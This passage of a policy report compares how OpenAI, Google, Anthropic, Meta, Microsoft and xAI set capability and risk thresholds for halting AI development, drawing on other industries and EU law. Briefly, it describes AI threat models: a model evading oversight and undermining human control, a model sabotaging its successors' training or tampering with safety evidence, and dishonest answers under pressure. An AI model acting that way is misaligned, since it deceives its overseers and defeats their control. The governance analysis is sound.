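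Astra spent several weeks at this stage. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities, but had not yet classified it. The framework allows for this gap by requiring OpenAI to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal finding.

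If the model has crossed a capability threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes stronger ones or a more limited release. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

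OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision, and can reject the advisory group's advice or decide without consulting it. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The real check on leadership is the board, which can reverse its decisions and whose Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions. But the procedure doesn't require leadership to wait for the board, so a reversal could come after the release.

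### Google's acceptance test

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published on 17 April 2026, has two tiers of capability levels. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Tracked Capability Levels, which are new in this version, are lower thresholds at which the harm could be significant but not severe. Google doesn't specify the boundary between significant and severe harm.

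There are five critical levels. Three concern misuse:

- The weapons level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.
- The cyber level applies the same test to high-impact cyberattacks.
- The manipulation level, which Google calls exploratory, concerns a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, again with severe harm as the likely result.

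The other two levels concern AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level once Google has used it to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

The framework has two tracked levels. One is a milder version of the weapons level. The other covers a model that understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further precautions, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control."

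Google accepts any model below all these levels for further development and release. It accepts a model that has reached a misuse level only if it judges that the weights are secure enough and that safeguards have made the residual risk of harm acceptable. In judging that risk, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what rival models already offer, and how often people have attempted such misuse. At a critical level, a safety case has to support the judgement about residual risk.

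The judgement about residual risk applies only to external release. Google can keep training a model that would help someone build a weapon, and use it internally, as long as the company considers the weights secure. For the levels on AI research and on evading oversight, the judgement also covers high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, but not further development.

Weak security is therefore the only thing in the test that could stop development, and Google can satisfy the security condition in several ways. For the critical levels, it recommends specific levels of protection on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. It can also pass a model if it judges that the existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what others give to similar models, or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The framework has no plain instruction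 to halt like OpenAI's.

Version 3.1 is firmer than version 3.0 in some ways. It drops the words "if, for example", which, as METR quotes them, introduced the acceptance conditions in version 3.0 and made them illustrations. It also sets acceptance conditions for models that might evade oversight, whereas Stelling and colleagues had found that an earlier version explicitly left these out. But it still assigns the release decision to "the appropriate governance function" without identifying that body.

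### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

Anthropic's higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The model crosses the threshold if it lets that team design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world, whom the team would have needed if it had only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic, like OpenAI, therefore uses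 a baseline from a fixed date.

The third threshold depends on how people use a system as well as what it can do. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. The question is whether such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

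The last threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research. It will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, so that even greater acceleration seems likely.

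Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as a 9-fold increase in scale:

3 × 3 = 9

A second such year would multiply the result by 9 again:

9 × 9 = 81

Progress at double the rate therefore means an 81-fold gain in a single year, rather than an 18-fold gain, because each year's 9-fold improvement multiplies the last. Doubling what each researcher gets done rarely doubles the rate of progress.

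The baseline is demanding too. Progress has to be twice as fast as both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the best sustained run it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. The July revision spelled out that AI tools can therefore double the rate of progress without crossing this part of the threshold. Suppose that progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without the tools, but stays at 9-fold with them. The tools have doubled the rate, since two 3-fold years make one 9-fold year, but progress is no faster than before.

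Anthropic excludes steady trends because it wants the test to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. This is reasonable, but it means that AI could come to account for half of the company's progress without triggering this test, leaving only the test about replacing staff to detect it. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and revised it in both April and July.

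OpenAI's fifth-of-the-time test, Google's acceleration level and Anthropic's doubling threshold mainly measure what models have already done inside the company. The companies therefore partly lose the main advantage of basing thresholds on ability, which is that ability can be tested beforehand. Anthropic recovers some of this advantage by also counting a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

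None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, although OpenAI has a Critical level for them and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability. Companies can evidently restrict a model when no threshold requires it, and Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its policy doesn't cover.

For each of the four thresholds, Anthropic lists the protections it plans to have and, separately, what it thinks every developer should be able to show. Crossing a threshold does not in itself stop development or deployment. Anthropic promises to delay them only for models past the automated-research threshold, and only in certain competitive situations.

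### Different ways to word a halt

Meta sets a higher bar for halting development than OpenAI does. Its framework, as quoted by METR in December 2025, calls for stopping development when a model would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios and Meta can't mitigate the risk. A model that does no more than existing tools wouldn't trigger a stop, however dangerous those tools are. Meta first pauses development to investigate whether other barriers to a real catastrophe remain. If they do, it updates its scenarios and assesses the model again. Otherwise, development stays stopped until Meta finds adequate safeguards. Meta withholds release at a lower threshold, when a model gives significant help towards a scenario without making it possible.

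Microsoft's wording is broader. The company promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds any risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, until "mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has an unusual rule that if its models pass a certain score on coding benchmarks before it has adequate tests for dangerous abilities, it will halt development until the tests are ready. This is a sensible reason to stop, since a company without a good test can't know whether its model has crossed a threshold, but the larger companies' thresholds don't cover it.

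The table compares the main rules. The rows for Meta and Microsoft follow the wording that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Framework | Trigger | What must stop | What permits resumption | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm | Release, in biology and cyber; large-scale internal use, in cyber | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Chief executive or delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse |
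| OpenAI, Critical | Model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm | Further development | OpenAI specifies safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard | As for High |
| Google, misuse levels | Model could help people cause severe harm (critical) or significant harm (tracked) | External release; also development if the weights are not secure enough | Acceptable residual risk and adequate security; a safety case at critical levels | "Appropriate governance function" |
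| Google, AI research and oversight levels | Model accelerates or automates AI research, or might evade oversight | External release and high-risk internal use; also development if the weights are not secure enough | As for misuse | As for misuse |
| Anthropic, automated research | Model could replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles | Development and deployment, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all close competitors have strong safety measures | A strong argument that risk is contained, or loss of the lead; in the other case, matching the competitors' safety | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
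| Anthropic, other thresholds | Help with chemical or biological weapons; potential for sabotage | Nothing automatically | No set condition | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the same exception |
| Meta, critical | Model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Development | Adequate safeguards, or a reassessment that lowers the risk level | Meta itself |
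| Microsoft | Any risk that Microsoft can't sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | Mitigation practices that meet the risk | Microsoft itself |

### How firm the promises are

METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development, but these promises differ widely. For development, METR counted OpenAI's instruction to halt, Google's acceptance test and NVIDIA's reference to mechanisms for pausing development "when necessary". The frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no conditions for halting development. The count predates Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026. METR used version 2.2, in which Anthropic promised to pause training if it lacked the required security. Anthropic would probably still be among the eight, because its current policy contains conditions for delay, though they are much narrower.

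Stelling and colleagues, who mostly work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, tried to measure how firm the promises are. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies scored lower for wording like "we may consider" than for "we will". Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall isn't due to immature science.

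One criterion asked whether a company has a clear policy to pause development when its safeguards fall short of the required standard. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest, at 50 per cent each, and the other eight scored 25 per cent or less. Each of the four lost marks for a different reason. OpenAI promised a halt but said nothing about withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic used weaker language about deployment than about training. Meta's threshold depended on what other tools could do. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. METR did not count that as a condition for halting development, which shows how much these tallies depend on the reader's interpretation.

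The scores measure only what companies wrote, and a company can do better or worse than its document. The study also used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34 per cent doesn't describe the current one. SaferAI had helped to write the third-placed framework, which scored 24 per cent and belongs to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. But the researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them for favouritism.

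They also found a case in which a company dropped thresholds it had set itself, which a score for a single document would not reveal. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

### Whether a conditional halt is worth having

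Critics argue that a halt is not a red line if it ends when the company specifies its own safeguards. They are right about the label, but the more serious complaint is that such a halt may not restrain the company at all. Read literally, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow the company to end a halt by writing a document. OpenAI sets the standard for safeguards, its own advisory group judges whether they meet it, and its chief executive decides whether to proceed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, points out that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that they work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

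Astra's release gives the critics some support. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model on 3 September, two days after classifying it as Critical. OpenAI itself judged that the safeguards were good enough. It had said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test Astra's cyber abilities before release, but under the framework outsiders only supply evidence and have no vote.

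OpenAI's defenders can reply that the literal reading is uncharitable because the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, and a document alone wouldn't do that. The threshold also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. A conditional halt also has a different purpose from a red line. It is meant to give the company time to make a model safe, whereas a halt that could never end would amount to a ban.

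This answers the criticism that the halt is empty, but not the concern about who decides when it ends. The companies' main excuse for leaving the standard open is that they can't yet know which safeguards a future model will need. Anthropic found that listing specific controls in advance was too rigid, and Google makes a similar point. They have good reason not to prescribe particular filters or locks years ahead, but they should still say how well the safeguards must work. A company could promise that attackers will get past its safeguards in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts without yet knowing how it will achieve this. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that scored above 10 per cent for measurable standards of that kind.

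Anthropic requires outside review of some risk reports. The requirement applies when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to assess the risk. At least one outside organisation with no financial interest in Anthropic must then review a nearly complete version and publish its opinion. The reviewer can disagree publicly but can't block a release.

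## Risk thresholds stated as probabilities of harm

A complete risk threshold limits the severity and probability of harm together, for instance by requiring that the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, specifies severity but not probability. California's law, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, likewise puts figures on deaths and damage but not on their probability.

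Companies have mostly avoided stating how much risk they will tolerate. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve company frameworks below 25 per cent on this criterion, and found that many thresholds rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. A company that states no limit still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily tell what that level is. With an explicit limit, they could also see when the company had loosened it.

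### How other industries chose their numbers

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, people may take the risk for its benefits, but they must keep it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

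An industrial site can pose a small risk to each individual and still kill many people in one accident, so HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE took this figure from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements, rather than from a theory of how much risk is right. HSE began publishing tolerable levels of risk because Sir Frank Layfield recommended it in his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Layfield also thought that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

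HSE says that its limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, far fewer than the limit allows. Public concern often matters more than the level of individual risk. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, within the broadly acceptable band, but HSE still pursued landlords who skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants in danger.

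Aviation has a much smaller number. Under FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, a system failure that would kill several people should have a probability on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. The figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials started from a rate of about one severe accident per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

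1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The 100 was an assumption, made because analysing every hazard together was impractical. The FAA keeps the resulting figure because aircraft designed under it have proved acceptably safe, but doesn't rely on it alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure, and a manufacturer can't use the calculation to show compliance if experience suggests the failure could realistically happen. The guidance also excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers must consider. This seriously limits aviation as a model for AI, where many of the worst scenarios begin with someone who intends harm.

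American nuclear regulators have come closest to the problem AI developers face, because the harm they want to limit is hard to calculate. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) explain in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants reactors to add no more than 0.1 per cent to their neighbours' existing risks of sudden death and of fatal cancer. To check this directly, analysts would have to trace an accident's effects from the reactor to the people downwind, so the NRC often uses an easier measure, the frequency of accidents that badly damage the reactor's core. The goal in NRC documents is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If 100 reactors only just met that goal, there would be about one such accident a century.

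An NRC advisory committee proposed that same figure in 1980 as a goal for large-scale melting of the fuel. According to NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the committee doubted anyone could show with great confidence that the true frequency was much lower, given complications such as sabotage and earthquakes, so it set a separate limit on how often a melted core should lead to a large release of radiation. Core damage is roughly comparable to a dangerous AI capability, since both come before the harm and are easier to measure. One great advantage of the nuclear measure is that accident studies show a significant margin between the core-damage goal and the health goals behind it, according to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. Nobody has shown a comparable margin for an AI capability threshold.

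### What a threshold for AI has to specify

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) surveys risk limits in several industries and identifies what an AI developer or regulator would have to decide before choosing a numerical threshold.

Setting a risk threshold starts with deciding which harms to count. A threshold that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter, because those scenarios account for only part of the total risk. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total allowed risk about the same.

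The period a limit covers also matters. A yearly limit would suit a company's planning, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so harm from a model released today could come after the year ends. The limit also needs a definition of which harms count as caused by the model. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could, for example, include attacks by people who use the model but exclude harm to workers whose jobs disappear.

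Where a danger existed before AI, a risk threshold would usually limit the marginal risk, stated in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Whoever sets the threshold must also decide whether the baseline includes models already on the market and, if so, which companies' models. If companies could count the models they expect rivals to release, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

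Regulators have set these thresholds by looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Most have copied, but thresholds vary widely across industries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Weighing costs against benefits is more principled, but the main attempt was crude. Maritime regulators calculated the ratio of benefits to deaths in aviation, using company revenue to measure benefits, and applied it to ships. Revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute to science. Koessler and colleagues conclude that governments have the most legitimacy to set thresholds, but want companies to start experimenting with them now.

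*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends thresholds for a selection of risks, from weapons to discrimination, and advises developers to aim for good thresholds rather than perfect ones. But a threshold can be too rough to use. Jackson and colleagues complain that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", a common way to describe help with biological weapons, identify the right danger but are too vague to enforce consistently.

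### A worked example

Suppose that Calder, the invented company that built Tern, has a stronger model and wants to know whether it can release it. Calder's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Its analysts estimate that 50 people a year try to carry out such an attack, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. With chances this small, they can simply add them up:

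50 × 1 in 1,000,000 = 50 in 1,000,000 = 0.5 in 10,000

The world has therefore used up half of Calder's limit before the new model arrives. Tests suggest that the model would quadruple each attacker's chance:

50 × 4 in 1,000,000 = 200 in 1,000,000 = 2 in 10,000

That is twice the limit, so Calder can't release the model unprotected. Filters and identity checks would deny it to 80 per cent of the attackers. Ten would still get the model's help, and the other forty would have the same chance as before:

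(10 × 4) + (40 × 1) = 80 in 1,000,000 = 0.8 in 10,000

The risk is now under the limit, so Calder can release the model. But all four inputs are estimates, and a large enough error in any of them would put the risk back over the limit. The table shows what happens if each input is ten times worse than Calder thinks, or as bad as it can be, while the others stay the same.

| Input | Calder's estimate | Much worse value | Risk with that value | Value at which the risk reaches the limit |
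|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers a year | 50 | 500 | 8 in 10,000 | About 63 |
| Each attacker's chance without AI | 1 in a million | 10 in a million | 8 in 10,000 | 1.25 in a million |
| Increase in that chance from the model | 4 times | 40 times | 4.4 in 10,000 | 6 times |
| Attackers who get past the safeguards | 20 per cent | 100 per cent | 2 in 10,000 | About 33 per cent |

As the last column shows, much smaller errors would put Calder over its limit. Only 13 more attackers a year would be enough, and it's hard to imagine anyone estimating their number that precisely. Calder could also overestimate the risk. If there were really 5 attackers a year, the unprotected model would bring the risk to only 0.2 in 10,000, and Calder would have delayed a useful product to build safeguards that its own limit didn't require.

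Calder's limit applies to the total risk, of which its protected model contributes 0.3 in 10,000. If five companies had equally capable models and equally good safeguards, and a different ten attackers got past each company's safeguards, all fifty attackers would have a model to help them and the total risk would be back to 2 in 10,000. If each company had promised only to keep its own marginal risk below 1 in 10,000, all five would have kept their promises.

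### Two ways to estimate the inputs

Researchers have proposed two main ways to do this calculation properly. Jackson and colleagues compare them, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Their comparison is favorable to both methods, since people who developed each one helped write it.

The scenario-based method works like a longer version of Calder's sum. Analysts pick representative attacks, sorted by attacker, target and method, and divide each one into steps. They use past incidents to estimate how often people attempt such an attack, how likely each step is to succeed without AI, and how much damage results. Experts then look at a model's scores on relevant tests and judge how much that level of ability would change each estimate. Because each estimate is a range, a computer runs the calculation many times with different values drawn from the ranges. This produces a spread of possible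 yearly damage and shows which steps hold attackers back. One group has applied the method to cyberattacks, using scores from two public hacking benchmarks.

The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. For example, the chance that an intruder goes unnoticed might depend on both the model's skill and the target's defences. When a test result or a real incident changes one part of the network, analysts can revise the rest. The method is meant to answer a narrower question, whether a risk has crossed a threshold that should trigger a pause or an audit. However, a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. The number of probabilities it needs also grows quickly, from 8 for an event with three yes-or-no causes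 to 1,024 for one with ten.

The scenario method can use fewer numbers, but usually by assuming that the steps are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Assuming independence can cause a large error. If an attack has five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the attacker has about a 3 per cent chance of completing all five if the steps are independent, but a 50 per cent chance if they all succeed or fail together.

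Both methods can count only the attacks that someone has thought of. Many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds on the risk, as the workshop's discussions suggested, whereas showing that a model meets a safety threshold requires an upper bound. A lower bound above the limit is enough to fail a model, but one below the limit doesn't establish that the model is safe.

Few experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so some researchers have used language models in place of experts to estimate risks. The models' estimates can correlate well with human ones, but the method is circular because the models are the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

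### xAI's percentages

xAI is unusual in having published numerical acceptance criteria. Under its framework of August 2025, a system was acceptable for deployment if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when nobody is pressing it.

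Both are pass marks for a test, not levels of risk. The first doesn't depend on how many people ask dangerous questions, what they could do with the answers, or how many people would die as a result. A model could refuse 96 per cent of restricted queries and still give a complete recipe in the other 4 per cent. A weaker model that answered every query with nonsense would fail the test, even though its answers would be no use to anyone. The same answer rate also poses a very different risk in a model with a thousand users than in one with a hundred million.

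Repeated attempts widen the gap. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that blocks one wording will often block similar ones. But an attacker who finds a weakness can reuse it.

The limit for dishonesty is harder to defend. A system that gave dishonest answers to 49 per cent of the benchmark's questions would pass. The same rate might be harmless in a chatbot that writes fiction and disastrous in an agent that reports on its own safety tests. More generally, as Jackson and colleagues say of tests of ability, a benchmark can show whether a model can do something but not how likely or serious the resulting harm would be.

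xAI's numbers do have a real merit. Anyone who can run the tests can tell whether a model has failed, which is more than most companies' promises allow. The answer rate could also feed into a proper risk estimate, as evidence for something like Calder's figure of 80 per cent.

### Discipline or false precision

Supporters of numerical limits, like supporters of red lines, want companies to commit themselves before they have a finished model to sell. Koessler and colleagues add that measuring risks in a common unit helps a company notice when it is spending heavily on a small danger while neglecting a larger one. A limit on harm also leaves engineers free to choose the safeguards.

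The nuclear record suggests that estimating risk has a further benefit, which comes more from the analysis than from the final figure. Siu and colleagues recount that risk studies showed how dangerous it would be for a plant to lose all its alternating-current power, and that in 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to withstand such a loss for a set time. The 2011 tsunami caused this kind of power loss at Fukushima.

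But Fukushima also gave the critics their best evidence. They pointed out that plant-by-plant studies estimated a much lower rate of major accidents than the worldwide record implied, and that the studies hadn't predicted the accident as it unfolded. Estimates from the worldwide record range from 1 to 20 core-damage accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, so the highest is twenty times the American goal. Siu and colleagues, who wrote for the NRC, answer that this highest figure treats the three damaged Fukushima reactors as independent accidents and lumps together plants with different designs and sites. That is a fair objection to the factor of twenty, but it doesn't make the low estimates right. The NRC's own *NUREG-1150*, a study of five American plants, warned readers to treat estimates below 1 in 100,000 a year with caution because of remaining uncertainties in the method.

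AI analysts have almost no data on the events they most want to predict, whereas nuclear analysts at least have decades of data on pumps and valves. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe against catastrophes that haven't happened, and that waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the forecast. A figure like 0.8 in 10,000 can therefore look like a measurement even though it is derived from a chain of opinions.

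A strict limit also gives companies a reason to understate risk. Calder could have brought its unprotected model's estimated risk down to the limit by assuming 25 attackers instead of 50. Few outsiders could have proved it wrong, because intelligence agencies have the best information about would-be attackers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or make their own. They also suggest that different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that none of them could easily manipulate the total estimate.

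The critics are right that the numbers can prove little, but their case for leaving them out is weaker. A company that releases a model because its help to attackers isn't "significant" has also made assumptions about how many attackers there are and how often they fail, but nobody can see those assumptions. Calder's table at least lets readers see which guess to dispute. So it makes sense to write the estimates down, but unwise to base the decision on them alone. The FAA and the NRC already treat much better numbers this way.

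### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a compromise in which a company uses a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. The company first chooses the risk threshold, then models how AI could lead to the harm to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. From then on, it relies mainly on the capability threshold, which is easier to test.

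Calder could do this with its existing figures. Let *m* be the number of times by which a model multiplies an attacker's chance. Without safeguards, the risk reaches the limit of 100 in a million when:

50 × *m* = 100, so *m* = 2

Any model that more than doubles an attacker's chance therefore needs safeguards. With safeguards that stop 80 per cent of attackers, the limit is higher:

(10 × *m*) + 40 = 100, so *m* = 6

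If a model multiplies the chance by more than six, those safeguards aren't enough, and Calder must improve them or hold the model back. Doubling was also the trigger Calder had chosen for Tern, but now the company could explain where it came from. Testers can compare *m* with the results of an experiment on volunteers, though a laboratory task is only a stand-in for an attack.

The threshold still depends on guesses about attackers, but these are now made at the start, before a finished model is waiting for release, when outsiders still have time to dispute them. A bad guess can still make the threshold unusable. If there were 100 attackers a year, they would reach Calder's limit without any help from AI, and no model that helped them at all could pass. Calder would then have to limit the marginal risk instead, and accept the problem of five companies each adding a little.

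Koessler and colleagues would set the capability threshold by weighing the calculation alongside expert judgement, established principles of safe design and the benefits of the capability. They would also keep the risk threshold as a check on later decisions, in case the capability threshold was set wrongly. An estimate above the risk threshold might oblige a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to bring in outside testers, without automatically stopping the release. The method could also loosen a company's rules. Developers have tended to ask whether a capability could lead to disaster without asking how likely that is, and Koessler and colleagues think this can make capability thresholds too strict.

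## Powers and duties to stop in law and public standards

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company whose model exceeds its risk threshold might have to tell a regulator. If Calder told a regulator today, the regulator could do very little in most countries.

Laws that bear on stopping AI take four forms. A ban on a practice forbids some use of AI outright. A condition for release keeps a system off the market until its developer has met a requirement. A power to suspend or recall lets an official or a judge stop a system that people are already using. A duty to disclose makes a company publish or report what it knows, but leaves the company to decide whether to stop.

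The choice between requiring permission to sell a model and relying on orders to stop matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is. If Calder needs permission, it loses money each week the doubt lasts, but if a government has to order it to stop, the model stays on sale while officials decide.

### The practices that Europe bans

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the best-known bans. The original list had eight entries and has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5 forbids social scoring, predictions that someone will commit a crime based only on profiling, and AI that manipulates people or exploits their age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause significant harm. Companies may not scrape faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, or use biometric data to infer someone's religion or sexuality. Employers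 and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person.

National authorities enforce these bans. Since August 2025 the Act has allowed fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Social scoring, one of the eight practices banned by Article 5 of the EU AI Act, is a red line in the strict sense because no safeguard makes it legal. Some of the other bans leave more room. For example, a prosecutor has to show that manipulation was likely to cause significant harm. None of the eight bans restricts what a model is able to do, so a company could sell a model capable of guiding a novice through making a pathogen without violating Article 5.

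### Europe's power to take a model off the market

The Act relies on the European Commission's power to suspend or recall models of that kind. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to news coverage that month, reproduced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), the new powers allowed the Commission to inspect models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers.

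The Commission would normally move towards a withdrawal in stages. It can demand documents from the developer, and a panel of independent scientists can send it an alert about a particular model. If the documents don't settle the matter, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It may then open a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Finally, it can ask the developer to comply with the Act, to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

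The Act is not entirely clear about what evidence the Commission needs. The Commission can demand extra safeguards only if its tests have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Act's term for a large-scale risk from the most capable models. The Act does not use that phrase for withdrawal or recall, which need only be necessary and appropriate. A developer could challenge a disproportionate order in the EU's courts, but the challenge would not in itself suspend the order.

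The Act's term "withdrawal" can also mislead, because withdrawing an AI system, as the Act defines it, only keeps the system from reaching new customers. Disabling it for people who already have it requires a recall.

The Act sets no deadline for any of this, so a contested case could easily last months. The Commission does not appear to have ordered a model off the market in its first four months with the power to do so. It also could not easily have acted much earlier in a model's life. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so Calder could train Tern to any level of ability without giving the Commission a reason to stop it.

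### Conditions for release

The EU's Code of Practice partly fills that gap. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. They may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, for instance by adding safeguards and reassessing the model, or by holding back, restricting, withdrawing or recalling it.

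On paper this is stronger than most of the company frameworks, since it covers development and recall as well as release. It shares their main weakness, which is that each company writes the criteria and applies them to itself. But a signatory's explanations now go to a regulator that can test the model. The Commission could open one of its dialogues with a company that called a risk acceptable on weak grounds. Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

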